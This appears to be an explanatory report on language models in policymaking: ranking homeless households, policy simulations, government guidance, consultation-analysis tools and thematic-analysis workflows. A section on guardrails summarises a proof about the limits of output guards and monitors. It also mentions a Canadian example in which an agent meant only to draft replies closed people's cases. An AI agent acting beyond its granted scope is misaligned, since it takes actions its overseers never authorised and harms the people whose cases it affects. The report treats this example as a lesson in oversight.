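They ran the whole procedure twice with each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's rho. Rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a household's positions in two rankings of n households. Like Kendall's tau, it ranges from −1 to 1. Cells with two values give the first run's result, then the second's.

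| Rankings compared | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's two runs | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek's two runs | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and the vulnerability score | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and the vulnerability score | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |
| Llama and the medical frailty score | −0.01, 0.12 | 0.09, −0.01 | −0.02, −0.03 |
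| DeepSeek and the medical frailty score | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.12, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.03 |

These figures are very low. Living in a car counted in a single adult's favour in one of Llama's rankings and against them in the other. Leaving a question blank sometimes affected a household's position.

The researchers tested whether the rankings predicted caseworkers' allocations by calculating the chance that a household that had received intensive housing help would rank above one that had not. Guessing gives 0.5. For single adults, the official vulnerability score reached 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores got above 0.57. The finding that models predict caseworkers' decisions worse than the scores do therefore rests mainly on the single adults, only 68 of whom received help. Caseworkers can offer only the housing available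 at the time, so no ranking by need would predict their decisions very well.

The paper gives no correlation between Llama's rankings and DeepSeek's. Its evidence that models disagree comes from a separate test, in which eight mostly larger models chose between households in ten published pairs. When given only a prediction of whether each household would become homeless again, seven models tended to favour the household with better prospects, while GPT-3.5 nearly always favoured the one at greater risk. Each model was fairly consistent when given the same pair again.

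This may help to explain why Llama's rankings in the table correlated negatively with the vulnerability score in both runs for all three groups, which would be surprising if the rankings were pure noise. The prompt asked which household to prioritise, without saying whether that meant the neediest or the one that would benefit most. St. Louis puts the neediest first, but Llama may have been partly following a different rule. If so, the wording of the prompt was as much at fault as the model's judgement.

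### A clearer question

A follow-up study supports the idea that the question matters. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used the St. Louis records again and added data on 500 emergency department visits at a Boston hospital. Their new prompt for comparing households defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even after receiving help now. It also asked for a short reason and allowed ties.

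Both studies tested Llama 3 8B. In the follow-up, the Kendall's tau between its two runs was 0.90 for single adults, 0.88 for families and 0.92 for young people, compared with a rho of 0.25, 0.13 and 0.20 in the earlier study. Tau is usually lower than rho for the same pair of rankings, so the change of measure cannot explain the rise. The number of comparisons cannot explain it either, since both studies sampled 40% of pairs. But the researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the definition.

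The follow-up also counted contradictions within a single run, where a model put household A above B, B above C, and C above A. The coefficient of consistency, zeta, is 1 minus the ratio of these circular triples to the largest number possible. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.93. In a long list, at most about a quarter of all triples can be circular, so these scores mean that about 2% to 5% of triples were circular.

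Llama's answers contradicted each other least on all four sets of cases. A third model, Qwen, gave the most stable rankings on all four, though its answers were usually the most contradictory. Agencies could therefore choose different models depending on which kind of consistency they check. The paper recommends starting with about 30 cases and all 435 comparisons between them. More comparisons will not help if zeta is low, but they probably will if zeta is high and the ranking still changes between runs.

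Pokharel and colleagues did not report whether the new, stable rankings agreed with the official scores or with caseworkers. They acknowledge that a model can be perfectly consistent and still biased. They already have the data to check whether Llama's negative correlations disappeared once the prompt defined vulnerability, which would be useful to know.

### From households to policies

Both St. Louis studies concern individual decisions, and the steps they tested carry over to policy work to different degrees.

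Repeating runs is easy to carry over to policy options. Four options make six pairs, so an analyst could ask about each pair 20 times in each order with 240 short prompts. Zeta is less informative with so few options, because at most two of the four triples can be circular, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Still, a circle among the top three options would show that the model does not consistently rank one option first.

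Stating priorities also carries over, but choosing them is a political decision. Ranking households by which are "most likely to need help again" would produce a different order from ranking them by which are "in most danger tonight", and probably different policies. An analyst who writes one of these priorities into a prompt to make the answers more stable has made a choice that a council might have wanted to make itself.

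Past decisions are the weakest part of the transfer, because few are comparable and the model's training data may include the outcomes of the famous ones. Matching past decisions may also be the wrong goal. Critics have accused the St. Louis questionnaire of bias against some groups, and a model that reproduced its scores exactly would reproduce any such bias.

An agency would need to keep its test cases and run them again whenever it changes the prompt, the procedure or the model. Llama went from 0.2 to 0.9 after changes to the prompt and procedure, with the same model. A new model could plausibly cause as large a change in either direction.

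### Simulations as a substitute for experience

Some researchers hope to make up for the shortage of past decisions with simulations in which language models play the people a policy would affect. One of the better arguments for this comes from emergency planning, where nobody can ethically run the real experiment. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked with a university's emergency preparedness team for about 16 months. They simulated a graduation ceremony with up to 13,000 agents that moved, talked and reacted to announcements. Older evacuation models treat a crowd largely as a physics problem and leave out most of what people say to each other.

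The team knew about earlier simulations but had not used them, because it doubted that they captured enough of the real situation. Li and colleagues gained its trust by starting with scenarios that it could check against real data. Early, imperfect versions also helped, because they prompted staff to explain details about roles and relationships that nobody had written down. The simulation later informed volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, which is policy work, though operational. The researchers did not present the results as forecasts, and *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) similarly recommends using a simulation to explore a problem rather than to predict what will happen.

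*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* accepts that the graduation simulation could save lives, but warns that an attacker could use the same tool to maximise harm. Likewise, a simulation of immigrants' behaviour could help a government design better services or more effective deportations. The paper's other main concern is validity. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government did not adopt, so a forecast about it is very hard to check.

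The paper proposes three preconditions for letting simulations inform consequential decisions:

- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Historical data about these groups partly reflects past discrimination, so developers should also check results against what the communities themselves report. If they cannot, they should leave the group out and say so prominently.
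- The people simulated should take part in choosing the scenarios and outcomes, in checking the model and in interpreting the results. They should also have a formal opportunity to contest that interpretation.
- Someone identifiable should be responsible for each important choice, someone other than the commissioning body should control the validation, and affected people should have a route to challenge how officials use the results.

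Developers would publish much of this in a report on how they built and tested the simulation, and update the report as officials use the simulation.

These conditions are demanding for a tool that a team uses only to find gaps in an evacuation plan. Starting with checkable scenarios also partly addresses the worry about validity, because an ordinary graduation happens every year and the team can spot errors in a simulation of one. It helps less with an attack on the ceremony, which the team most needs to prepare for.

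The case for the preconditions is much stronger when a simulation is used to choose between policies for people with little power. For example, the Barcelona simulation of homelessness policies had no action for living in a flat, an omission that somebody who had been homeless would probably have noticed.

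## What does guidance for policy officials ask them to do?

Few officials could run all of these tests before an urgent briefing. They are more likely to have written guidance from a government or a university. Most of this guidance asks officials to do some version of seven things: choose suitable tasks, protect data, check claims against their sources, name a responsible person, look for groups the model under-represents, disclose the use, and stay able to work without the model. These requests are mostly sensible, but little of the guidance is binding, and officials can often follow or ignore it without leaving any evidence either way.

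### Who wrote the guidance and whom it binds

The most recent guidance aimed specifically at policymaking is the CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency), which Fourie and colleagues published in July 2026. Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab says the principles came out of a webinar it held with South Africa's Presidency. The South African government had recently withdrawn a draft national AI policy because its reference list included invented sources. Under the principles, each government chooses its own AI system and guardrails.

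The Bennett Institute for Public Policy (2025), at the University of Cambridge, published an 80-page guide by Aleksei Turobov for senior officials and policy teams in the UK. In its announcement, *Balancing innovation and accountability*, the institute calls the guide "tried and tested" but describes a series of conversations with civil servants, not a trial.

The UK Government (2025) had released its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* a month earlier. It sets out ten principles for every kind of AI. The government's AI Knowledge Hub website adds shorter pages. Its index, *How-tos and resources*, describes them as updating the Playbook. In July 2026, the index still marked the pages on governance, law and security as drafts.

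Canada has two relevant guides. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, updated in August 2026, covers chatbots and similar tools. The newer *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* covers agents, which can produce text and also take actions such as sending an email. In Singapore, the Civil Service College's journal, ETHOS, published *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article of advice by Harvard computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman.

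| Guidance | Whom it binds | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (Fourie and colleagues) | Nobody | A named person and a statement of how officials used the model |
| Turobov's guide (Bennett Institute for Public Policy) | Nobody | A central register of risks |
| Playbook (UK Government) | Mostly advice, but it restates some binding duties | A public record of algorithmic tools used in decision-making, and an assessment of some uses of personal data |
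| Two guides (Government of Canada) | Advice, alongside a binding directive on individual decisions | A notice to the official's manager, records of important uses, and logs for agents |
| Article in ETHOS | Nobody | None |

A government can make the same advice a rule for its staff. The British Columbia government's *Policy on the use of generative AI* states that employees "must" review what a model produces for accuracy. Managers can then enforce the requirement, but the rule may not give them a way to check whether the review happened.

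### Choosing the tasks

The Government of Canada sets the clearest limit. It allows policy staff to brainstorm with a model and to use its output as evidence once they have validated it, but tells them not to use these tools "to recommend, make or interpret policy". Turobov similarly wants models to inform decisions but not determine them, and sorts uses into four levels with different safeguards for each. The UK Government warns against fully automated decisions and against using AI on its own where it could cause serious harm. These warnings exclude very little policy work, because a minister or a council nearly always makes the final decision.

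Canada's limit is harder to apply because its guide on agents recommends using them to gather public sources and internal guidance "to draft policy options". The two guides are compatible if drafting options is different from recommending one. But if an official receives three options and one is much better argued than the others, the official has more or less received a recommendation.

AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* gives an example of how a chatbot's answer can contain a political choice. If someone asks for the best way to reduce traffic congestion, the chatbot might recommend congestion charges because they are efficient, or public transport because it serves people on all incomes. Both answers are factually defensible, so an official could check every claim in either and still not notice the political choice.

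The Government of Canada offers an easy partial remedy, which is for officials to form their own views before asking a model for ideas. It also tells officials not to use generative AI when "factual accuracy or data integrity is needed", which would rule out nearly all policy work if they took it literally. A few lines later, it gives a more workable instruction, that officials should not use content if they cannot confirm its quality.

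### The dispute over restraint

In late September 2026, the UK's Government Digital Service published *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, a Knowledge Hub page marked as a draft. It told staff to use AI only when needed, and to consider whether a spreadsheet or search engine would do. If they did need a model, they should pick the smallest suitable one and write as few prompts as possible. The page added that there was no need to say thank you (Haslam, 2026, *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots*).

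Within days, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, ordered changes. Koopman (2026) reports in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that Narayan accepted that energy and running costs mattered, but said "encouraging AI adoption and scaling up its use across the public sector" mattered too. The new version puts more weight on responsible use. It still tells officials to check outputs for errors and bias, protect sensitive information and take responsibility for their work. Narayan said the government was reviewing similar pages.

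The change probably has one benefit for policy work. The draft had suggested choosing GPT Instant over GPT Thinking. GPT Instant uses less energy but may produce a worse analysis of a difficult problem. For a housing policy, saving a few pence would not be worth that risk.

The phrase "only when needed" had also set a simple limit on which tasks officials used AI for, and that limit is now lost. The Playbook still tells officials to be open to the conclusion that AI is the wrong tool, but they now know that a minister wants them to use it more. The episode also shows that guidance is a weak protection, because a minister who dislikes a sentence can have it changed within a week.

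### Protecting data

Draft policies usually contain information that is not yet public. The UK Government forbids staff to enter official information into public tools such as ChatGPT unless the government has published it or cleared it for publication. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* recommends letting staff use public tools for information classified up to OFFICIAL, the level for routine business. Australian staff could therefore be allowed to enter an unpublished options paper that UK staff could not.

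The Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which is responsible for the Australian guidance, argues that restricting access to AI tools does not remove demand and leaves staff unprepared. *Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT* (Villegas, 2025) reports on more cautious guidance, which a newspaper obtained through a freedom of information request. It warned staff not to share policy details with AI tools, or anything else they would not tell a member of the public.

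The Australian argument is reasonable for material that really is routine, but a prompt can reveal a policy even if the official attaches no document. Anyone who asks a public chatbot to compare a car park with rent grants "for the mayor's March announcement" tells the provider what the city is considering and when. A tool the department controls avoids much of this problem, and the British, Canadian and Australian governments all prefer one for sensitive work. Turobov's guide also sets some fixed limits for public models, including a ban on entering SECRET material.

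### Checking claims and finding what is missing

Fourie and colleagues want officials to treat all model output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources and, where necessary, with a specialist. The Government Digital Service tells staff to ask the model for its sources and confirm any figures. Officials can catch false statements this way, but not information the model left out.

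The ETHOS article is mainly about omissions. Doshi-Velez and Glassman point out that an official can easily ignore an irrelevant sentence in a summary but cannot react to a concern that the summary leaves out. They distinguish between summarising documents and suggesting ideas. A summary's omissions are at least well defined, because they are whatever is in the documents but not in the summary, whereas nobody has a complete list of ideas to compare a model's suggestions with.

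For summaries, they propose software that groups the material left out of the summary so that an official can skim it. With public comments, most groups might be greetings and repetition, but one might contain problems facing carers that were too varied for the model to combine. For ideas, they suggest sorting the proposals by cost or by who benefits, which might show that every proposal is expensive or helps only one part of the city.

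This is more practical than CRAFT's fairness principle, which asks officials to identify the people the model has under-represented at each stage and find other sources about them. An official who does not know a group is missing may not know where to look. Asking the same model for a list of missing groups could easily leave out the same ones. Doshi-Velez and Glassman note that people from one community do not all write alike, so software that guesses which community a comment came from would not solve this either. They think a diverse team may have to check.

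Doshi-Velez and Glassman also disagree, in effect, with the Bennett Institute for Public Policy, which suggests starting with tasks such as analysing consultation responses, "where success can be easily measured". They doubt that anyone can certify a summariser in advance, because what counts as a good summary depends on what the official needs it for. A tool that passes a test on one consultation may therefore fail on the next.

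Speed and the number of people who answered yes to a fixed question are easy to measure. Omissions can be measured too, but only if somebody reads some of the replies each time. Suppose a department will accept a summary that misses the main point of up to 2% of replies. If an analyst reads 150 replies chosen at random and finds every main point in the summary, the department can be about 95% confident that the true rate of omissions is below 2%. This takes perhaps a day, which is reasonable when thousands of people have replied. The sample might include no replies from a group that sent only ten, so the analyst would have to look for those separately.

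### Naming a person and disclosing the model

Fourie and colleagues want a specific person to answer for each decision a model contributed to. The UK Government divides responsibility between a senior responsible owner, who answers for the use of AI in a project, and individual users, who answer for the outputs they rely on. If a briefing contains an invented figure, the fault is clearly the user's. But users may never find out if the department's tool drops handwritten replies from every consultation, so the senior owner would need some way of noticing.

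The Government of Canada says each AI agent needs a named owner and a delegate to cover absences, and that the department should pause the agent if the owner leaves without handing it over. A department could apply the same rule to a saved prompt that a policy team shares.

In CRAFT, Fourie and colleagues want officials to disclose their use of language models because people need to know how a policy was drafted before they can accept it as legitimate. Officials therefore need to disclose only a little when a model corrects grammar, but much more when it contributes to the substance. Unusually, CRAFT does not treat undisclosed use as plagiarism, because the model's text is not another person's work.

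The Government of Canada wants officials to state at least which system and version they used. It also suggests stating the purpose and how far they checked the output. Disclosures often fall short of this. Fourie and colleagues explain that a model helped them collect and synthesise sources, criticise the text, draft a table and edit the final version, but they do not name the model. The government's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work*, a one-page summary for staff, names Copilot as the tool used in editing but does not give the version.

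Who is told about the use of a model matters as much as what they are told. In one Canadian example, an official who uses a model to summarise information for a director discloses this in a quick note at the bottom of the email. The director may know that a model wrote the first draft while the people affected by the policy do not. Under the guide, officials should also be open about any "significant" use during the policy process, but it does not define "significant".

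### Staying able to work without the model

CRAFT's first principle, control, includes keeping the ability to do the work unaided. Fourie and colleagues worry that officials who rely on a model to gather evidence and write drafts will gradually lose those skills, and that institutions may come to depend on a supplier who can change the terms without notice. The UK Government suggests fallback processes in case a department has to switch a system off, but these deal with a sudden failure better than with a gradual loss of skill.

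The Government of Canada gives the most specific guidance. It advises having human experts occasionally do an AI agent's task by hand and comparing the results, which may show that either the agent or the people need retraining. For policy work, a team could write every tenth options paper without a model and ask a senior colleague to judge a mix of aided and unaided papers without knowing which were which. If the unaided papers got worse over a year, the team would have evidence that its members' own skills were declining. Few teams are likely to do this voluntarily, since the unaided papers would take longer and might embarrass the people who wrote them.

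### Technical and organisational guardrails

Nearly all of these requests are organisational guardrails, which work only if people follow them. Technical ones work even when an official is tired or has not read the guidance, which mentions several:

- Filters can remove sensitive details from a prompt or block certain answers, and a department can log every exchange. The UK Government notes that this is possible when a department connects to a model through its own software. If staff use a public website, the department has to rely on training them.
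- Upload blockers and data loss prevention tools, which the Australian Government recommends, stop certain files or data from leaving the department.
- Restricted sources confine a model to documents that the department supplies. The Government of Canada advises this for institutions that deploy their own tools.

A department could also require the tool to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim and reject any quotation that does not appear in the source documents. This would stop invented quotations, but not real ones taken out of context. Restricting the model to supplied sources has a similar weakness, because it cannot use a relevant study that nobody supplied.

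The two kinds of guardrail therefore work best on different problems. Software can detect a national insurance number in a prompt much more reliably than a tired official can, but it is far less likely to detect that a summary misrepresents carers' complaints.

### What no filter can guarantee

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves that some rules about a model's output cannot be enforced perfectly. The proof concerns a model that could produce any finite text. Such a rule, called an output policy, is a set of forbidden texts, and a guard is a program that blocks a text or lets it through. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden text and nothing else.

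They prove that a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a text is forbidden. Such an algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with a perfect guard could decide whether a text is forbidden by searching the model's possible outputs for a prompt that produces the text, then checking whether the guard blocks it.

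A guard for an undecidable policy therefore makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, someone could add them to the program as exceptions and produce a perfect guard, which is impossible.

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always check whether a text complies, and so is a rule that every quotation must appear in the source documents. A ban on computer programs that would ever delete a file is undecidable, because no algorithm can determine this for every program. An idealised ban on false statements is also undecidable, because no algorithm can settle every question even in arithmetic.

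The proof does not show how often a guard fails in practice. A guard that is wrong about infinitely many texts could still be right about every text an official sees. The result also does not rule out a perfect guard for two-page papers. Only finitely many texts of that length are possible, so for any fixed rule a perfect guard exists in principle as an enormous list. In practice, somebody would first have to define "misleading" precisely enough to decide which papers go on the list.

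Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning state how many errors are acceptable, under what conditions, and who reviews the mistakes. The 2% limit for consultation summaries is one such rule. Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions if it sees each action beforehand and can stop it. This result supports the Government of Canada's advice to give agents narrow permissions, such as "draft only".

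Even then, someone has to identify the right actions. In one of the Canadian guide's illustrative examples, an agent meant only to draft replies started closing people's cases, because certain actions in the ticketing system closed them automatically.

### A two-page options paper

Suppose that an official uses a model to help write a two-page paper for the council on the choice between a monitored car park and rent grants. The official says that the paper meets all seven requests, and the council publishes it. A local resident could check some of this:

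| Request | What the resident can check | What rests on the official's word |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Almost nothing | Who chose the options and wrote the recommendation |
| Data protection | Nothing, without the tool's logs | What the official typed into the model |
| Original sources | Whether each cited source exists and supports the claim | Whether the official looked for evidence the model had missed |
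| Named person | Whether the paper gives a name | Whether that person had time to review it properly |
| Under-represented groups | Which groups the paper mentions | Whether anyone looked for others |
| Disclosure | Whether there is a note about the model | Whether the note is complete |
| Working without the model | Nothing | Whether the official could have written the paper alone |

Checking the sources is the resident's best option because it tests the quality of the work and doesn't require the official's cooperation. For most of the guidance's other requests, the paper shows at most that the official filled in a box. If the council keeps the paper private, as governments often do with advice to ministers, the resident cannot check anything.

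A request for official records might help show whether AI shaped a policy paper, but the relevant records may not exist. Canada's access-to-information law covers documentation about generative AI that an institution holds. However, the Government of Canada regards material from brainstorming and drafting as likely to be transitory, so officials may not have to document it. The US National Archives has likewise advised that agencies' use of AI does not automatically create federal records (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Canada also has a public register of AI systems, listed in the Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*, but someone who knows that a department has a drafting tool still can't tell whether it shaped a particular paper.

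Under the Canadian advice, a department should log an agent's actions and key inputs and outputs when the agent gathers sources and drafts options, but there may be no record if an official gets the same text by chatting with a model. This distinction makes sense if the main danger is that the software will do something unauthorised. In policy work, the danger is more often that the text will persuade someone, and the same text is just as persuasive whether it comes from an agent or a chat.

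The official could make the paper much easier to check by keeping the prompts and answers with it, along with a dated list of options written before using the model. If that list included paying churches to let people park overnight, and the published paper didn't mention the idea, a councillor could ask why it was left out. These records would not prove that the official had reviewed the draft carefully.

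## At which points in the work should experts be involved?

Experts can usually change more by helping to choose the question, the documents and the themes, and by adding options before anyone ranks them, than by reviewing a finished options paper, where omissions are hard to spot. An hour of this early work probably also achieves more than an hour spent checking how a model sorted each document.

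### Four ways to read 63 documents

In a 2026 study in the journal *Data & Policy*, Aleksei Turobov, who wrote the Bennett Institute's guide, and the economist Diane Coyle compared four ways of dividing this work between people and software. As Leam describes, they tested each workflow on the same 63 English-language United Nations documents about AI, dated 2017 to 2024. The task was thematic analysis, in which an analyst labels meaningful passages with short codes and then groups the codes into themes.

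| Workflow | Who or what reads first | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | Five experts | The standard of depth for the other three | Hard to extend to a large archive |
| Assisted chat | A customised GPT-4, following written instructions | 713 codes with quotations, from which the researchers built 12 themes | Some spurious output, so people had to check throughout |
| Scripted pipeline | A program that sends each document to a GPT model | 473 codes with quotations, and 57 overlapping themes that the researchers reduced to nine | It treated every document separately |
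| Topic model | Statistics on which words occur together | 14 rough topics | No quotations to check |

Only the experts' close reading caught relationships and assumptions that the texts left unstated. For example, a resolution on sharing AI with poorer countries might rest on the unstated assumption that they will always buy it from richer ones. Requiring a quotation for every code makes the codes easy to check but steers the model away from anything the text does not state.

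The comparison used the experts' reading as the standard, so it could not reveal what the experts had missed. The counts also depend on the model, which dated from 2024 and could not process very long documents, so current models would probably produce different numbers. Turobov and Coyle's main finding should hold for longer. They found that automation moved human judgement to the set-up and the end of the analysis rather than removing it.

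### The question and the documents

An expert can fix a badly framed question by rewriting one sentence before an official gives it to a model. After the briefing is written, the same correction could mean repeating the whole analysis. Suppose the city in the car-park example has received 5,000 replies to a consultation about people living in vehicles. An official could ask a model how to reduce the number of vehicles parked overnight, or how to keep the people inside them safe. Towing is a plausible answer only to the first question. AlgorithmWatch warns that small changes to a prompt can substantially change how the answer frames a problem, in ways the user may not have intended.

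The choice of documents also limits what a workflow can find. Turobov and Coyle used only English documents from the UN, so no workflow could have found a concern that appeared only in French or only in a company's files. In the city's case, a housing officer might know that the shelter count took place on one night in January, when many vehicle dwellers had gone to stay with relatives. A topic model can help with choosing documents by showing, with little effort, which parts of a large archive deserve a closer look.

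Data rules may also affect which documents are selected. Both workflows that used a language model sent documents to a commercial provider. If a city is not allowed to send its caseworkers' notes to one, the analysis will lack them, and someone who knows what the notes contain should say in the briefing that they are missing.

### Writing the instructions

*Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024) includes the protocol for the assisted workflow. The protocol gives the model the role of an academic expert and sets three steps: code the text, group the codes, then search again for passages specifically about AI. It also defines a code, fixes the columns of each output table and requires a direct quotation for every code. Turobov and Coyle now regard this protocol as a governance document because it records how the evidence was produced.

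Experts can improve a protocol by settling ambiguities that a programmer would not know about. For example, a resident might support a monitored car park "but not next to the school". Someone who has followed the local debate will know that the proposed site is next to the school, and that counting such comments as support or opposition could change which side seems to have the majority.

A good protocol can also stop working. In late April 2024, the customised model stopped giving word-for-word quotations and offered only paraphrases. Turobov and colleagues tried more than ten new versions without getting the quotations back, and had to compare the paraphrases with the original texts by hand. They attributed the change to new policies at OpenAI, partly based on ChatGPT's answer when they asked it. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025)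 reports a milder version of the problem, in which the tool's developers had to rewrite and retest their prompts whenever they changed models.

### Checking extracts

In the 2024 pilot, errors appeared about once every 15 to 20 documents. Some were quotations that the model made up from its own summary, and others were wrong labels, such as "AI Governance" for a passage about how to design AI systems. Random checks are poor at finding such rare errors.

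As an illustration with an invented error count, suppose that 14 of the 713 codes were spurious, or about 2%. An analyst who checks 50 codes at random will miss all 14 with a probability of

(699/713) × (698/712) × … × (650/664) ≈ 0.36.

So the analyst would find nothing wrong about 36% of the time. The analyst would need to check nearly 140 codes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one spurious code. At the pilot's actual error rate, 63 documents would contain only three or four errors. If there were four, a sample of 50 codes would miss them all about 75% of the time.

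A better plan is to have software check all 713 quotations and an expert read the passages that support the briefing's main conclusions. A random sample is still useful for estimating how common the remaining errors are.

It would help if the model's output showed which classifications were doubtful. The Department for Transport checked the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, but these indicated near certainty for every classification tested, including those that human reviewers considered wrong. The department suggests looking instead for replies that the model classifies differently across several runs.

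### Merging the themes

The scripted pipeline analysed each document separately, so its 57 themes overlapped. Turobov and Coyle reduced them to nine in two passes, first merging similar themes and then resolving the remaining overlaps. They wrote the criteria themselves and, in their view, whoever writes the criteria decides which themes exist. If the city merges "the car park will cost too much" with "towing costs too much", the council will learn that residents worry about costs, but it won't learn that many of them think the present policy is the expensive one.

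In Consult, the British government's tool for grouping consultation replies, software proposes themes for each question, and policy staff edit and approve them before a language model assigns each reply to one or more themes. Reviewers can then correct the assignments. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's first use in a live consultation, which the Scottish Government held on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The four policy staff who reviewed the themes knew which decisions the replies had to inform, and edited the themes accordingly. For example, they split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics into one for each characteristic.

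The experts' involvement was not a clear success. The work took longer than they expected and did not get easier with practice. They felt the list had to be perfect because they could not edit the themes after approving them. Reviewers later marked 14% of replies as containing something not on the approved list. The model used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. When reviewers went back to these replies, they often found the missing theme on a longer list that the software had produced before condensing it. They concluded that they should have trusted the original themes more and changed them less.

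In a later version, policy staff started from the long list. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, found that reviewers chose "None of the above" for only 4.5% of replies. The longer list may have helped, but the two consultations also differed in topic and scale.

Experts can judge a list of themes much better if they have read some of the replies. The Department for Transport's theme-finding tool, working without help, found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified (75%). In live use, staff therefore read a random sample of replies before approving the list. This took one to five hours per 100 replies. For 5,000 replies with 15 main themes, each appearing in at least 5% of replies, the department's calculator suggests reading 120 replies to be about 95% confident of seeing every theme.

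Finding the concerns of small groups would still require a separate search, because a sample of that size would miss a concern raised in only ten of the city's 5,000 replies about 78% of the time. The department's tool processes every reply and lists rare but potentially important points separately. An expert could review that list and judge which concerns would matter even if only one person had raised them.

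### How accurately do the tools sort replies?

The British evaluations measure accuracy with an F1 score. Suppose the tool assigns themes A and B to a reply, and a reviewer assigns A, B and C. Both of the tool's themes were right, so its precision is 1. It found two of the three themes, so its recall is 0.67. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.8.

| Test | Questions | Did reviewers start from the tool's answers? | Average F1 |
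|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | 6 | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | 17 | Yes | 0.82 |
| Transport tool, blind test | 11 | No | 0.75 |
| Transport tool, live use | 7 | Yes | 0.93 |

The transport tool's two scores may differ partly because the tests used different questions, and probably also because of anchoring, where people stay close to an answer they have already seen. Two small comparisons also suggest anchoring. In the blind test, two of the department's researchers independently coded 50 replies to one question and agreed with each other more (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77) than the tool agreed with the human coding (0.60). In live use, on 50 replies from residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, the tool's kappa with a reviewer was 0.92, higher than the 0.75 between two people.

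The disability-benefits evaluation was much larger, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 replies. Incubator for AI reports that Consult matched a reviewer exactly on 73% of replies, while two reviewers matched each other on 65%. This gap could appear however good or bad the tool's labels were, so it is not enough to support Incubator for AI's inference that the tool is at least as good as a human process. If two reviewers start from the tool's labels and each changes 20% of them at random, each will match the tool on 80% of replies, but they will match each other on only about 64%.

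The result is somewhat reassuring, because if Consult had made many obvious mistakes, both reviewers should have made the same corrections and ended up closer to each other than to the tool. It is much weaker evidence about mistakes that neither reviewer noticed. The two percentages also come from different sets of replies, and policy staff gave further feedback on the themes in between.

Replies from an organised campaign allow a fairer comparison, because the Incubator for AI scored its tool, Consult, and two reviewers on the same replies. Consult's F1 scores were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers' score against each other was about 0.48. In the next phase, with one reviewer per reply, Consult scored 0.86. So large a jump suggests that more than the tool's accuracy changed, perhaps the themes or the way people reviewed them.

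Both Consult evaluations also found that corrections had little effect on the ranking of themes, which Makinson and colleagues call "the key driver of policy recommendations". In their worked example, though, Consult put theme A first with 318 replies and theme B second with 277, while after the reviewers' corrections B had 329 and A had 250. The same three themes stayed in the top three, but a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received a different answer.

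The median review took 23 seconds in the Scottish evaluation and 19 seconds in the other. Most replies were short, so this does not prove that reviewers were careless, but it would take separate experiments to show whether people notice errors at that speed. The Department for Transport makes formal checks of the sorting optional and prefers to spend people's time on approving themes and interpreting results. That seems right for common themes, as long as officials report rough proportions and keep checking a sample, but replies that fit no theme need a closer look.

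This human work also limits the savings. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government page about Consult, early tests suggested that Consult made analysis 400 times cheaper. The Department for Transport estimates that its own tool saves only 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, because people still have to review the themes, interpret the results and write the report.

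### Weighing options with simulated stakeholders

Once officials have the themes, they need options. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a way to improve a draft with simulated stakeholders. RAND, an American research organisation, borrowed the idea from metaheuristics, which are search methods that repeatedly make small changes to a solution and keep the improvements. The procedure has four steps:

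1. A prompt sets out the policy's objectives, resource limits and risks, and describes several virtual stakeholders.
2. The model, playing each stakeholder in turn, criticises the current draft and suggests changes.
3. The model accepts the changes that improve how well the draft meets the requirements overall, and writes a new version.
4. The stakeholders review the new version, and the cycle repeats.

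RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025) illustrates this with a strategy for reducing violent crime. The resulting draft was more detailed and better aligned with evidence than one produced by a plain request. RAND calls the work a very small pilot and says such drafts are suitable only for starting a discussion within a larger process led by people.

The same model generates the criticism, revises the draft and judges whether it has improved. If its criticism leaves out the fact that some vehicle dwellers work nights and need to sleep during the day, ten more rounds may not reveal it. An expert can help by correcting the descriptions of the stakeholders and by asking what "overall" improvement means, since a change that slightly benefits five groups but ruins the plan for a sixth might be accepted.

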